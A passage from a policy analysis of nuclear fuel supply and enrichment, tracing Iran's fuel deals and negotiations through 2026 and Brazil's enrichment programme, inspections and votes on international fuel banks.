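The loss of American fuel is a clearer case. The United States supplied the Tehran research reactor, which started operating in 1967 and makes medical isotopes. It originally ran on uranium enriched to 90%, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran* (2026). Washington stopped supplying fuel after the revolution, and Iran says it never got back about $2 million it had already paid. Argentina later converted the reactor to 20% fuel and delivered about 116 kilograms of it in 1993. By 2009 Iran expected to run out soon and needed a new supplier.

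### Bushehr: Russian fuel without a promise to stop enriching

The West German company Kraftwerk Union began building two power reactors at Bushehr, on the Persian Gulf, in 1975. It stopped work in 1979 and never resumed it. Iraqi aircraft bombed the site during the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s. In 1995 Russia agreed to finish one of the reactors, with an output of about 1,000 MW.

The United States objected for years, partly because Iran might extract plutonium from the spent fuel. Russia dealt with this concern in a fuel agreement signed with Iran in February 2005. Russia would supply fuel for the reactor's first ten years, and Iran would return the spent fuel after it had cooled. Iran would therefore have electricity without enriching uranium for the reactor or keeping the plutonium.

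The first delivery came late. In 2007 Russia said Iran had fallen behind with its payments, which Iran denied. Western officials said Moscow had privately told Iran that it would get no fuel until it suspended enrichment. Russia delivered about 82 tonnes between December 2007 and January 2008, though Iran had not suspended enrichment. President Bush supported the delivery and argued that Iran no longer needed to learn how to enrich. Iranian officials replied that Natanz, their main enrichment plant, would fuel another reactor, a 360 MW unit that they planned to build at Darkhovin and that Iran still has not finished.

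Bushehr has run on Russian fuel since 2011. The Security Council's sanctions on Iran allowed these deliveries, which continued after the United States reimposed its own sanctions in 2018. The Russian contract shows that Iran will rely on a foreign supplier if the supplier does not ask it to give up enrichment. It also weakens Iran's economic case for Natanz, because Iran's only operating power reactor already had a supplier.

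### Offers for stopping, 2005 to 2008

In October 2003, a year after Natanz became public, Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment. It renewed the suspension in November 2004 while the four governments negotiated. The Europeans wanted a permanent end to enrichment, and in August 2005 they offered fuel supply assurances, nuclear cooperation and trade in return for a binding commitment to pursue no fuel-cycle activities beyond building and running light-water power reactors and research reactors. Iran called the offer an insult, citing its rights under Article IV of the NPT, and restarted its uranium conversion plant at Isfahan within days.

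Russia then proposed a compromise in which Iran would convert its uranium to hexafluoride at Isfahan and a joint company would enrich it in Russia. Iran would help finance the company but would have no access to the centrifuges. This arrangement closely resembled Eurodif, with Russia in France's place, and the centre that Russia later founded at Angarsk. In February 2006 Iranian officials announced an agreement in principle, but they wanted to keep some enrichment at home for research, which the United States and the Europeans would not accept. In March Iran's foreign ministry said the proposal was no longer under consideration, and in April Iran announced that it had enriched uranium to 3.5%.

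In June 2006 the United States, China and Russia joined the three European governments in a larger offer. Iran would have to suspend enrichment during the talks and until the IAEA had settled its open questions about the programme. In return the six powers would help build new light-water reactors, make Iran a partner in an enrichment plant in Russia, and set up a reserve holding up to five years' supply of fuel for Iran alone, under IAEA supervision. The IAEA bank, by comparison, could keep a single reactor running for about three years and would have to serve every eligible country. The Security Council demanded the suspension in July. Iran replied in August that it was ready for serious talks but would not suspend enrichment first. The Council imposed sanctions in December.

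The six powers repeated the offer in June 2008, adding legally binding fuel guarantees and a promise to treat Iran like any other NPT member without nuclear weapons once they had regained confidence in its programme. To get talks started, they also suggested a six-week freeze, during which Iran would add no centrifuges and the powers would seek no further sanctions. Iran did not accept the freeze. In May it had proposed international enrichment consortia, including one in Iran. Foreign partners could own part of such a plant and monitor it closely, but the centrifuges would be on Iranian territory. Iran raised this idea again several times.

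Under all these offers, Iran had to stop enriching first and would receive the benefits later, and the sanctions and the Eurodif dispute gave it reasons to doubt that the benefits would come. But the 2006 offer addressed Iran's stated fear of a fuel cut-off with a five-year reserve, and Iran did not try to negotiate a larger or more secure reserve.

### The fuel swap of 2009

In June 2009 Iran asked the IAEA to help it buy new fuel for the Tehran research reactor. The United States saw a chance to get uranium out of Iran. On 1 October in Geneva, Iranian negotiators agreed in principle to a swap, and the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, drafted the terms.

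Iran would send Russia 1,200 kilograms of uranium enriched to about 3.5%, in one shipment before the end of the year. Russia would enrich it to just under 20%, and France would make it into fuel for the reactor. Iran would receive about 120 kilograms of fuel roughly a year later. The Arms Control Association puts the reactor's consumption at 5 to 7 kilograms a year, so this fuel would have lasted at least 17 years.

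The other governments chose 1,200 kilograms because it was most of Iran's stock and roughly enough for one bomb if enriched further. Replacing it would have taken Iran about a year, which would have left time for wider negotiations.

The plan failed in Tehran, where President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad defended it but conservative politicians attacked it, as did the reformist leader Mir-Hossein Mousavi, who had lost to Ahmadinejad in that summer's disputed election. Iranian officials then asked for a simultaneous exchange on Iranian soil, in several smaller batches. They argued that Iran, having paid Eurodif and received nothing, could not hand over its uranium and wait a year. The United States and its partners refused because an exchange in batches would have left Iran with enough material for a weapon throughout the exchange. In November the IAEA passed on a US-backed offer to hold the 1,200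 kilograms in escrow in Turkey until the fuel arrived, but Iran did not accept it.

In February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to 20% itself, saying it needed the material for the research reactor.

### The Tehran Declaration

Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, and Turkey's prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, revived the swap. On 17 May 2010 they and Ahmadinejad announced that Iran would deposit 1,200 kilograms of LEU in Turkey and receive the reactor fuel within a year. Until the fuel arrived, the uranium would remain Iran's property, and Iran and the IAEA would monitor it. If the other side did not deliver the fuel, Turkey would return the uranium. Iran had dropped its demands that the exchange take place in batches and on its own soil.

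The United States rejected the deal. Iran's stock of low-enriched hexafluoride had grown from about 1,760 to about 2,430 kilograms since the previous autumn, so giving up 1,200 kilograms would leave it with about enough for a weapon. The declaration also did not require Iran to stop enriching to 20%, though the fuel would have removed its reason for doing so. The day after the declaration, Washington announced a draft sanctions resolution, which the Security Council adopted on 9 June with Brazil and Turkey voting against it. Brazil's government felt misled, because President Obama had described a transfer of 1,200 kilograms to Turkey as a useful step in an April letter to Lula.

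The declaration is some evidence that Iran's distrust of suppliers was sincere, since Iran agreed to send its uranium abroad once Turkey had promised to return it if the deal was not honored. But Iran had passed up a similar arrangement in November and changed its mind only when new sanctions were close. Critics suspected that it just wanted to delay the sanctions, and because the deal was never carried out, neither view is certain. In February 2012, Iran loaded the first fuel plates it had made itself into the reactor, which greatly reduced the value of any later offer of research reactor fuel.

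### The 2015 agreement: a cap on enrichment

The talks made progress after the United States accepted that Iran would keep some enrichment. Hassan Rouhani, a former nuclear negotiator, became president in August 2013. In November he agreed to interim limits, and in July 2015 Iran and the six powers concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action.

For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kilograms of hexafluoride enriched to that level. For ten years it could enrich with only 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges, the IR-1, all at Natanz. It had to stop enriching at Fordow, a second plant inside a mountain near Qom, and apply the Additional Protocol. In return, the other governments lifted most nuclear sanctions. Iran could also buy 20% fuel abroad for the Tehran reactor, and it later received some from Russia in instalments. In December 2015 Iran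 shipped more than 11 tonnes of LEU to Russia in exchange for natural uranium.

An IR-1 does roughly 0.9 SWU a year, so the permitted machines could do about 4,600 SWU. Bushehr needs about 146,000 SWU a year, so Natanz could have covered 3% of the demand of a single power reactor. Starting from natural uranium, the same machines would have needed about 13 months to make 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for one of the more efficient bombs. The governments had aimed for about a year, long enough to detect the attempt and respond. Iran's negotiators had therefore fought for years, under heavy sanctions, to keep a plant with almost no commercial value, which shows that Iran's aim for its enrichment plants in 2015 was not a competitive fuel industry.

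The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits of the 2015 nuclear agreement, but President Trump withdrew the United States from it in May 2018 and restored sanctions. A year later Iran began exceeding the limits in steps, enriching uranium above 3.67% in July 2019 and returning to 20% in January 2021. In April 2021, days after sabotage at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, it began enriching to 60%.

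The IAEA estimated Iran's stocks as of 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing its nuclear sites. The table compares those estimates, as reported by the Arms Control Association, with the needs of Iran's reactors.

| Enrichment | Stock | Possible civilian use in Iran | How long the stock would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5% | 6,024 kg | Bushehr, if Iran could make its fuel assemblies | Under four months |
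| Up to 20% | 184 kg | Tehran research reactor | 26 to 37 years |
| Up to 60% | 441 kg | None of its reactors | – |

Iran had too little uranium of the grade a power station uses, but enough of the grade a small research reactor uses to last a generation. Its officials said the uranium enriched to 60% was for making medical isotopes, which most producers now make from low-enriched uranium. Measured by separative work, enriching uranium to 60% takes about 97% of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. If enriched further, Iran's 441 kilograms of 60% material would be enough for ten or eleven bombs, at 25 kilograms of uranium per bomb.

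### The consortium idea and the strikes of June 2025

Trump returned to office in January 2025, and American and Iranian negotiators began indirect talks in April, mediated by Oman. At the time, Iran rejected the "Emirati model", under which a country buys its fuel and gives up enrichment by treaty, according to Kommersant's *США заявили о готовности поставить Ирану ядерное топливо* (2026).

At the end of May the United States suggested that Iran and its neighbours enrich uranium together in a regional consortium, which would supply its members with fuel and be monitored by the IAEA. According to Kommersant, Iran was open to the idea in June but unwilling to give up control of its own plants. The Americans wanted enrichment in Iran to end once the consortium was working, while Iran would join only if the consortium enriched on Iranian soil. Supreme Leader Ayatollah Ali Khamenei argued on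 4 June that even a hundred power stations would be useless to Iran without enrichment, because it would have to ask the United States for fuel.

Fuel from a consortium would have been harder to cut off than fuel from Russia's Angarsk centre, because several governments would have had an interest in the consortium's output. But Iran had already lost fuel from a shared plant abroad. The risk for the United States was that if the partnership broke up, Iran would keep the trained staff and possibly the machines from a plant on its soil.

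The talks ended in war. On 12 June the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran had broken its inspection obligations by failing since 2019 to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites, according to the agency's November 2026 report, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian. Also on 12 June, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which the agency planned to inspect on 13 June, the day Israel started bombing. American aircraft struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the campaign ended two days later. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

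### Free fuel and the war of February 2026

Talks resumed in Muscat on 6 February 2026 and moved to Geneva later that month. On 20 February Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that the United States had not asked for zero enrichment and that Iran had not offered a suspension (Reuters' *US not seeking zero enrichment in talks, Iran's foreign minister says* (2026)). Six days later, both zero enrichment and a suspension were under discussion.

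American officials have described their offer of free fuel in different ways. Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, told Fox News about discussions of a ten-year halt to enrichment, during which the United States would pay for the fuel (TASS, *US offered Iran free nuclear fuel for 10-year uranium enrichment halt*). *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that other officials described the offer as "free nuclear fuel forever" when speaking to reporters. In a briefing on 3 March, Witkoff spoke of free fuel for Iran's research reactors.

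The value of the gift depended on which reactors it covered. At the 2025 price, a year's enrichment costs at most about $30,000 for the Tehran reactor and about $16 million for a reactor the size of Bushehr. Even the larger sum is small compared with the cost of the sanctions, so the savings were unlikely to change Iran's mind.

According to Witkoff, the Iranians called free fuel "an assault on our dignity" and insisted on their right to enrich. He concluded that they had never wanted the fuel. The Arms Control Association objected that no experienced negotiator would have been surprised, because Iran had treated enrichment as a matter of sovereignty for decades. Trump had also left the 2015 agreement while Iran was keeping to it, and had joined Israel's strikes on Iran in 2025 during talks. American fuel would require a 123 agreement, which Congress could block. Nothing indicates that the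 negotiators discussed how the United States would guarantee delivery, so Iran's refusal does not show whether it would accept a reliable guarantee.

On 26 February, Iran made a counter-offer to pause enrichment for several years, which would have been its first pause since 2006. It would then enrich only as much uranium as its reactors needed, up to 20%, without building up a stock of gas. The IAEA would have wide access, and Araghchi later said that Iran had also offered to dilute its 60% uranium. The Arms Control Association considered the planned programme too large and the limits too loose, but saw them as an opening position.

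On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed Khamenei. The offer of free fuel, which came after the two sides had argued about fuel for more than twenty years, had lasted two days. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said on 2 March that the agency saw no structured programme to make nuclear weapons in Iran.

### The June memorandum and the offers since

A ceasefire took effect in April, though violence continued. American negotiators asked that spring for a 12-year moratorium on enrichment and the transfer of Iran's 60% enriched uranium to a third country, according to Kommersant. Before the two sides reached a preliminary deal in June, Iran's state news agency said any final text would include the country's right to enrich uranium and keep its enriched material, AFP reported in *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US*.

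The United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 June, which gave them 60 days to negotiate a full agreement. According to Outlook India, the memorandum named dilution under IAEA supervision as the minimum solution for the enriched uranium but set no amount or timetable. It left enrichment and Iran's "nuclear needs" to the final deal. An American official had suggested that this deal would suspend enrichment for several years instead of banning it permanently. *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* (Davenport, 2026) called the change pragmatic and proposed that Iran could send the diluted uranium to the IAEA bank in Kazakhstan. Iran itself would not be able to draw on that bank.

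The memorandum lapsed in mid-August without a final deal, mainly because the two governments could not agree on the Strait of Hormuz, the oil route that Iran had blocked. At the end of the month, the Trump administration rejected a return to the June terms, according to i24NEWS's *Trump administration rejects return to preliminary Iran deal framework* (2026).

The United States kept the fuel offer open. In August its energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that it had repeatedly offered to supply uranium for Iranian reactors, but that Iran's programme had never had anything to do with commercial enrichment (Hong Kong China News Agency's *美國能源部長：美願向伊朗供應商用濃縮鈾* (2026)). In September he told Bloomberg that the United States could provide fuel from outside Iran if Iran gave up enrichment. He added that American forces would confront Iran if it refused and continued a secret weapons programme (Charter97's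 *США предложили поставлять ядерное топливо Ирану* (2026)). Neither account mentions a quantity, a price or a guarantor, so in these respects the offer was vaguer than the 2006 package with its five-year reserve.

Iran has since shifted the argument from fuel to ending the war. At indirect talks in New York in September, Araghchi offered to reopen the strait and resume nuclear talks within a week if the United States lifted its naval blockade and oil sanctions and restored the ceasefire. Trump rejected the offer, according to Ravid's *Trump says he rejected the latest Iranian proposal* (2026). At the end of October, a draft framework obtained by Al Arabiya allowed Iran either to send its highly enriched uranium to a third country or to dilute it (i24NEWS, *Draft US-Iran framework outlines possible transfer of enriched uranium to 3rd country*, 2026). But on 11 November Iran's security chief,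 Mohsen Rezaei, repeated that the uranium would not leave the country (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). Four days later the foreign ministry said that Iran would not suspend or reduce enrichment to get a deal, according to *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

By 1 December 2026 the talks were still deadlocked, though Qatar was trying to revive them (The Times of Israel, *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, 2026). It is unclear whether Iran is enriching any uranium. Grossi said in October that he saw no sign of Iran repairing the bombed plants, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, but his inspectors have not seen those plants since June 2025. Iran says it will not admit them until the war has ended for good and the United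 States has met its conditions. In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*).

### Why Iran kept enriching

Distrust of suppliers better explains Iran's bargaining than its decision to enrich. Its negotiators argued about who would go first and who would hold the uranium, and in 2010 they accepted a swap in which Turkey would hold it, though they had turned down a similar one months earlier. The American withdrawal from the nuclear deal in 2018 gave Iran another good reason to distrust suppliers. But a government that mainly feared a cut-off could have protected itself more cheaply by buying several years' worth of finished Russian fuel for Bushehr and storing it on site. The enrichment plant at Natanz offered little protection, because it was far too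 small to fuel Bushehr and Iran relied on Russia for the fuel assemblies.

The case that Iran wanted the option of building a weapon rests largely on what it hid and on how highly it chose to enrich uranium. It built Natanz without telling the IAEA and kept the site secret until an exile group revealed it in 2002. In September 2009 it told the agency about Fordow, days before the United States, Britain and France announced that they knew of it. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. If fitted with IR-1 machines, the plant would have needed more than 50 years to enrich one year's fuel for Bushehr, but about six months to enrich Natanz's reactor-grade uranium further and produce enough for a bomb. American intelligence agencies and the IAEA also concluded that Iran had run an organised weapons programme until 2003.

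They found no evidence that Iran restarted its weapons programme. American intelligence agencies still judged in 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon and that Khamenei had not reauthorised the programme. The evidence therefore suggests that Iran wanted to be able to build a bomb quickly but had not decided to build one. Enrichment to 60% is consistent with this, but Iran may also have wanted a bargaining chip. It raised the enrichment level after the American withdrawal and the sabotage at Natanz, and offered in 2026 to dilute the material. The two motives are hard to separate, because the uranium gave Iran leverage only by bringing the country closer to a weapon.

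National status would explain why Iran turned down free fuel and in 2015 accepted a programme too small to be commercially useful, since a token plant is enough for a government that wants others to recognise its right to enrich. Status alone cannot account for Fordow, however, because prestige does not require a secret plant inside a mountain. Since 2025 Iranian officials have also justified keeping the uranium by saying that giving it up would expose the country to more attacks, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency.

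Domestic politics shaped the timing of Iran's decisions. It suspended enrichment under a reformist president, Mohammad Khatami, resumed it in the months after Ahmadinejad took office and limited it under Rouhani. Ahmadinejad's rivals helped to block the 2009 swap, and in December 2020 parliament passed a law that required enrichment to 20%, days after assassins killed a leading nuclear scientist. But every government since 2003 has insisted on eventually enriching uranium in Iran, so a change of leaders could allow a pause or a cap, though probably not a permanent end to enrichment.

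A firmer offer could help show whether Iran enriches mainly for secure supply, for status or to keep a weapons option. The United States or Russia could deliver several years of finished fuel to Iran in advance, so that no supplier could cut it off in the short term, and ask Iran to suspend enrichment for a long period in return. Iran should accept if it is worried mainly about supply, and might accept if it cares about status and the text recognises its right to enrich. If it refused even with that recognition, it would be much harder to believe that it did not want a weapons option. So far every offer has either left the fuel in foreign hands or required Iran to give up something first.

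The IAEA needs to account for the 441 kilograms of uranium, since missing cylinders would suggest that Iran was keeping its weapons option open. At the Isfahan plant, the number of centrifuges and the way Iran connected them would show whether the plant was meant to produce reactor fuel in bulk or small amounts at high enrichment, and dust samples could show what it had made. Iran declared the plant only on the day the Board found Iran in breach, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters.

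## Brazil: national enrichment and opposition to the fuel banks

Like Iran, Brazil lost its American fuel supply and later built its own centrifuges. It also voted against the Russian reserve at Angarsk. But Brazil is weaker evidence than this history suggests that unreliable suppliers drive countries to enrich. The enrichment programme that succeeded belonged to the navy, which wanted to power a submarine, and the country's two power reactors still run mostly on uranium enriched by foreign companies.

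### From Westinghouse to the jet nozzle

The generals who ruled Brazil from 1964 to 1985 decided in 1970 to seek bids for the country's first nuclear power plant. Westinghouse won, and in 1971 it began building Angra 1, a reactor of about 600 MW on the coast between Rio de Janeiro and São Paulo. Some Brazilian scientists had wanted a reactor that ran on natural uranium, because Angra 1 would make Brazil dependent on uranium enriched in the United States.

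Their fear looked justified in 1974, when the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped taking new orders while Brazil still had requests pending. In June 1975 Brazil signed an agreement with West Germany for eight reactors of 1,300 MW each and plants for the whole fuel cycle, including enrichment and reprocessing. Squassoni and Fite's 2005 article *Brazil as Litmus Test* attributes Brazil's haste to the American announcement, the 1973 oil shock and competition with Argentina for military and technological prestige.

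The closure explains the timing better than the aim, because Brazil had wanted enrichment for more than twenty years. According to *A Brief History of the Brazilian Nuclear Program* (Cirincione 2004), Admiral Álvaro Alberto, head of the national research council, went to West Germany in 1953 to buy experimental centrifuges, but the United States blocked the deal. In the early 1970s a state nuclear company advised the government to order several reactors at once and ask for enrichment and reprocessing technology in return. The German agreement followed this plan closely.

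Washington could not stop the German sale, but it persuaded West Germany to require inspections of the technology it transferred. The Dutch, West Germany's partners in Urenco, opposed passing on the centrifuge designs, so Brazil got the jet nozzle enrichment process instead. In this process, operators mix uranium hexafluoride with a large amount of hydrogen or helium and blow it at high speed around a tight curve. The heavier molecules swing outwards, and a blade splits the stream into a richer and a poorer part. Pumping so much light gas takes a great deal of electricity and produces heat that the plant has to remove. In 1986, a Brazilian government commission put the cost of the plant at Resende, inland from Rio, at $280 million, according to Dalaqua's 2019 history of Brazil's centrifuges. The method was a failure, and the plant's operators shut down the pilot cascade before it had enriched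 any uranium. Of the eight German reactors, only Angra 2 has produced electricity, starting in 2000.

### The navy's secret centrifuges

The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 ended American nuclear supplies to Brazil because Brazil refused to open all its plants to inspection. The next year, the military government started a secret nuclear programme outside international inspection. According to Squassoni and Fite, the armed forces disliked depending on foreign equipment and on the inspections that came with the German technology. They also suspected that the German jet-nozzle enrichment process would profit only the Germans.

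The navy worked on centrifuges with a nuclear research institute in São Paulo. Its team enriched uranium in the laboratory by 1982, and President José Sarney announced this in September 1987. In 1989 the authorities said that the navy's pilot plant at Aramar, also in São Paulo state, had made small amounts of uranium enriched to 20%. A former navy minister told a congressional inquiry that the navy had kept the work secret to protect it from foreign pressure. Despite its slogans about technological independence, the programme relied partly on foreign supplies. Dalaqua mentions 200 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride from China and centrifuge parts bought abroad.

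The army and air force had projects of their own, but only the navy's worked. The army planned a graphite reactor suited to making plutonium, while the air force studied laser enrichment and dug a shaft 300 metres deep at Cachimbo, in the Amazon, apparently for a nuclear test. Sarney said in 2005 that the military had sought nuclear weapons to counter Argentina. Cirincione judged that the armed forces had agreed only on acquiring the ability to build a nuclear explosive, which they described as peaceful, and that the submarine, international standing and technological autonomy mattered at least as much. Both accounts can be true, since different officers wanted different things.

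### Inspection by a neighbour

Argentina returned to civilian government in 1983 and Brazil in 1985. In November 1985 their presidents signed a joint declaration on nuclear policy, and in 1988 Sarney invited Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, to tour the Aramar plant. Brazil's 1988 constitution restricted nuclear activity to peaceful purposes. In September 1990 President Fernando Collor threw two shovels of lime into the Cachimbo shaft to show that Brazil had given up the weapons option.

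In July 1991 Brazil and Argentina founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country's inspectors check the other's plants for the agency. Later that year both governments, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party agreement, which took effect in 1994. It opened all nuclear material in both countries, including at the navy's sites, to inspection by ABACC and the IAEA. The two agencies try not to duplicate each other's work, but the IAEA has to make enough of its own measurements to reach independent conclusions.

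Brazil joined the NPT in 1998 without an offer of fuel in exchange and without giving up enrichment. By then its military government had gone, and it was no longer competing with Argentina for a bomb. According to Squassoni and Fite, Brazil joined on three assumptions: that it would accept no more inspection than it already had, that it would have a guaranteed right to peaceful nuclear energy, and that it could keep and expand its plants. Brazilian governments have treated later demands for more inspection or less enrichment as attempts to change these terms.

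### The dispute over Resende

In 2000 the state fuel company, Indústrias Nucleares do Brasil (INB), hired the navy to equip a commercial enrichment plant at Resende. The navy builds the centrifuges, keeps ownership of the technology and leases the machines to INB.

The IAEA's inspectors needed to see the cascade halls, because an operator can rearrange the pipes between centrifuges to make highly enriched uranium. Brazil wanted to cover the centrifuges. It said they spun on magnetic bearings of a unique and commercially valuable design, and it reportedly worried that two hours' notice of an inspection would be too little time to hide them. Brazil twice refused the inspectors access early in 2004, according to press reports. Critics doubted the bearings were worth protecting, because Urenco had tried something similar and dropped it. They suspected Brazil was hiding a design copied from Urenco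 or obtained from Pakistan. Others estimated the plant could make enough weapons-grade uranium for six bombs a year, which Brazil angrily denied.

The timing made the dispute worse. A. Q. Khan had just confessed to selling centrifuges, and that February President Bush had proposed treating newcomers to enrichment less favorably than countries that already enriched uranium. Brazil counted as a newcomer because its Resende plant was not yet running.

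Brazil and the IAEA settled in late 2004. Brazil could keep the bearings covered in the first module of four cascades but had to redesign the casings in later modules. The IAEA added seals, cameras or similar measures where uranium gas enters and leaves the cascades, so inspectors could follow the uranium without seeing the whole centrifuge. The settlement left in place a weakness that Squassoni and Fite note in the standard inspection method, which does not measure what each centrifuge can do. An operator could therefore understate the plant's capacity and use the rest to enrich undeclared uranium. Centrifuge plants in other countries have the same weakness, but inspectors see less of the machines at Resende.

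### How much of its fuel Brazil makes

In 2005 forecasters expected Resende to supply about 60% of the needs of Angra 1 and 2 by 2010. In 2017 it supplied 14%, according to Kassenova, Florentino and Spektor, who visited the plants for a study published by the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university. INB completed the first phase in November 2022, when it inaugurated the tenth cascade. This gave the plant a capacity of 70,000 SWU a year, enough to meet 70% of Angra 1's needs, according to INB's Freire (2022).

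That percentage leaves out Angra 2, which is twice as large. At 146,000 SWU a year per 1,000 MW, the two reactors need about 275,000 SWU a year, so Resende can supply roughly a quarter of that. The table, based mainly on the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Brazil*, shows how Brazil gets the rest.

| Step | Done in Brazil | Bought abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | 43 tonnes of uranium in 2022, roughly a tenth of yearly needs | 330 tonnes from Rosatom for 2023–2027, already converted to hexafluoride |
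| Conversion | Only a small navy plant for its own use | Mostly France in the past; Russia under a 2025 contract |
| Enrichment | Resende, about a quarter of yearly needs | Urenco and Russia |
| Fuel assemblies | Resende, for both reactors | Westinghouse assemblies for Angra 1 |

Conversion is the weakest point in Brazil's fuel supply. INB has to send any uranium it mines abroad to be converted to hexafluoride before Resende can enrich it. If foreign suppliers cut Brazil off, the centrifuges would stop once they had used up any stock of hexafluoride. Conversion makes up only about 5% of the cost of nuclear fuel, but budget cuts led INB to postpone its planned conversion plant in 2017, and INB has said that the investment makes sense only if Brazil mines much more uranium.

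Brazil also buys from rival suppliers. It signed the 330-tonne contract with Rosatom in December 2022, ten months after Russia invaded Ukraine, when Urenco was still doing most of Brazil's enrichment. In 2025 it hired a Rosatom company to convert and enrich 275 tonnes of Brazilian uranium concentrate. The deal was worth about $40 million, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and a Chinese company was among the losing bidders. Having both Russian and European suppliers probably protects the Angra reactors from a political cut-off more than Resende does.

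INB plans 30 more cascades. It expects to meet the enrichment needs of Angra 1 and 2 by 2033 and of the unfinished Angra 3 by 2037. If the new cascades match the first ten, the whole plant will produce about 280,000 SWU a year, just enough for the two existing reactors. Angra 3 would need almost 200,000 more, so INB would have to install better centrifuges or more of them.

The World Nuclear Association puts the cost of both phases at about $730 million, though this figure depends on the exchange rate. That is $2,600 per SWU of yearly capacity, more than twice what Urenco spent in New Mexico. With a 30-year loan at 7%, repayments would be about $59 million a year, before electricity and staff. Buying the same amount of enrichment at the 2025 American price would cost about $30 million a year. INB reported in 2000 that it would be profitable only if Brazil finished Angra 3 and the company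 sold fuel abroad.

### Two votes and a refusal

On 25 November 2009, two days before the IAEA's Board voted on the Angarsk reserve, an American diplomat discussed the plan with Santiago Mourão, who headed the disarmament department of Brazil's foreign ministry. According to the US Embassy in Brasilia's cable *Nuclear Fuel Banks* (2009), Mourão called a decision "premature" and wanted to know how a bank would work, who could draw on it and when. He suggested a small working group that would include likely customers such as Malaysia. The embassy expected Brazil to abstain, because the ministry did not like to block a decision unless a vital interest was at stake, but Brazil voted against the reserve.

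Brazil probably shared the other opponents' fear for their Article IV rights. Missing details are unlikely to fully explain its opposition, since the draft agreement with Russia already set out who was eligible and how delivery would work.

Brazil's own reasons for abstaining on the IAEA bank a year later are harder to establish because, as Horner noted, statements explaining such votes generally stay confidential. The closest thing to a public explanation is a statement to the Board by the G77 (2010), a bloc of developing countries that includes Brazil. It affirmed every state's right to its own enrichment and objected to a "donor-driven decision". The bloc did not want contributors, including private ones, to influence the IAEA. It also complained that the plan did not ensure that anyone would turn the uranium into fuel, and did not make clear who would compensate customers for late or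 missed deliveries or who would pay for the bank if donations ran out.

These were sensible questions, but Brazil makes its own fuel assemblies, so the lack of a fabrication guarantee mattered more to other countries. Brazil did not oppose foreign fuel as such, and had helped to broker the Tehran Declaration in May 2010. The IAEA's plan also left recipients free to enrich, which may explain why Brazil went from voting no to abstaining. Brazil could use the bank if all its suppliers failed, because the four-party agreement provides the inspections that the bank requires, but the British guarantee would exclude it because it also requires the Additional Protocol.

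Brazil has refused to sign the protocol for several reasons. Brazil (2026) repeated at that year's NPT review conference that non-proliferation could not advance separately from disarmament by the nuclear powers. Brazilian officials also worry about industrial espionage and inspectors' access to the submarine programme, and say the protocol could interfere with ABACC.

The objection about ABACC is the weakest. Brazil and Argentina modelled ABACC on Euratom, whose members have accepted the Additional Protocol while keeping their own regional inspectors. The concern about espionage has more substance, although the 2004 settlement showed that inspectors and operators can agree on which equipment to keep covered. The submarine raises an unsettled legal question, because no state without nuclear weapons has operated a nuclear-powered one.

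### What Brazil wanted from enrichment

Memory of the American cut-off influenced Brazilian policy. It hastened the agreement with Germany, and the 1978 Act strengthened the case of officers who wanted technology that no foreign government could withhold. But Brazil has bought most of its enrichment from foreign companies for over forty years and still has no conversion plant. It would probably have built one if its main fear had been another cut-off.

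Brazil needed its own centrifuges for its nuclear submarine because existing supply guarantees cover only peaceful use. The navy plans a reactor that runs on uranium enriched to about 4.3%, made at Aramar. Kassenova et al. (2019) put the cost of the submarine at 12.4 billion reais, excluding the prototype reactor. The navy hoped to finish it by 2029, but Kassenova et al. expected delays. The four-party agreement allows Brazil to apply special procedures to uranium in a submarine instead of the usual inspections. The IAEA (2024) reports that it proposed safeguards for this purpose to Brazil and ABACC in late 2022.

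The navy also had its own interest in national enrichment. According to the World Nuclear Association, Brazil is the only country without nuclear weapons whose military leases enrichment technology to the civilian industry. Dalaqua argues that the centrifuges allowed the programme's supporters to turn "nuclear autonomy" into a national goal. She also notes that the submarine project was dormant for much of the time until a 2008 agreement with France. During those years, the contract with INB gave the navy a customer and probably helped keep its engineers and workshops together.

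Brazil also had a more distant hope of exporting enriched uranium. It has large uranium deposits, and in 2004 its science minister, Eduardo Campos, predicted that it could become one of the few countries supplying enriched fuel to the world. An earlier plan to sell to Argentina and China had come to nothing. In 2016 INB agreed to send Argentina four tonnes of enriched uranium oxide for a small reactor, but its enrichment plant covers only a quarter of domestic needs, which leaves little to export. Exports cannot justify the enrichment capacity Brazil has built so far, but wanting to keep the option open may have made it wary of schemes designed to limit the number of countries that enrich uranium.

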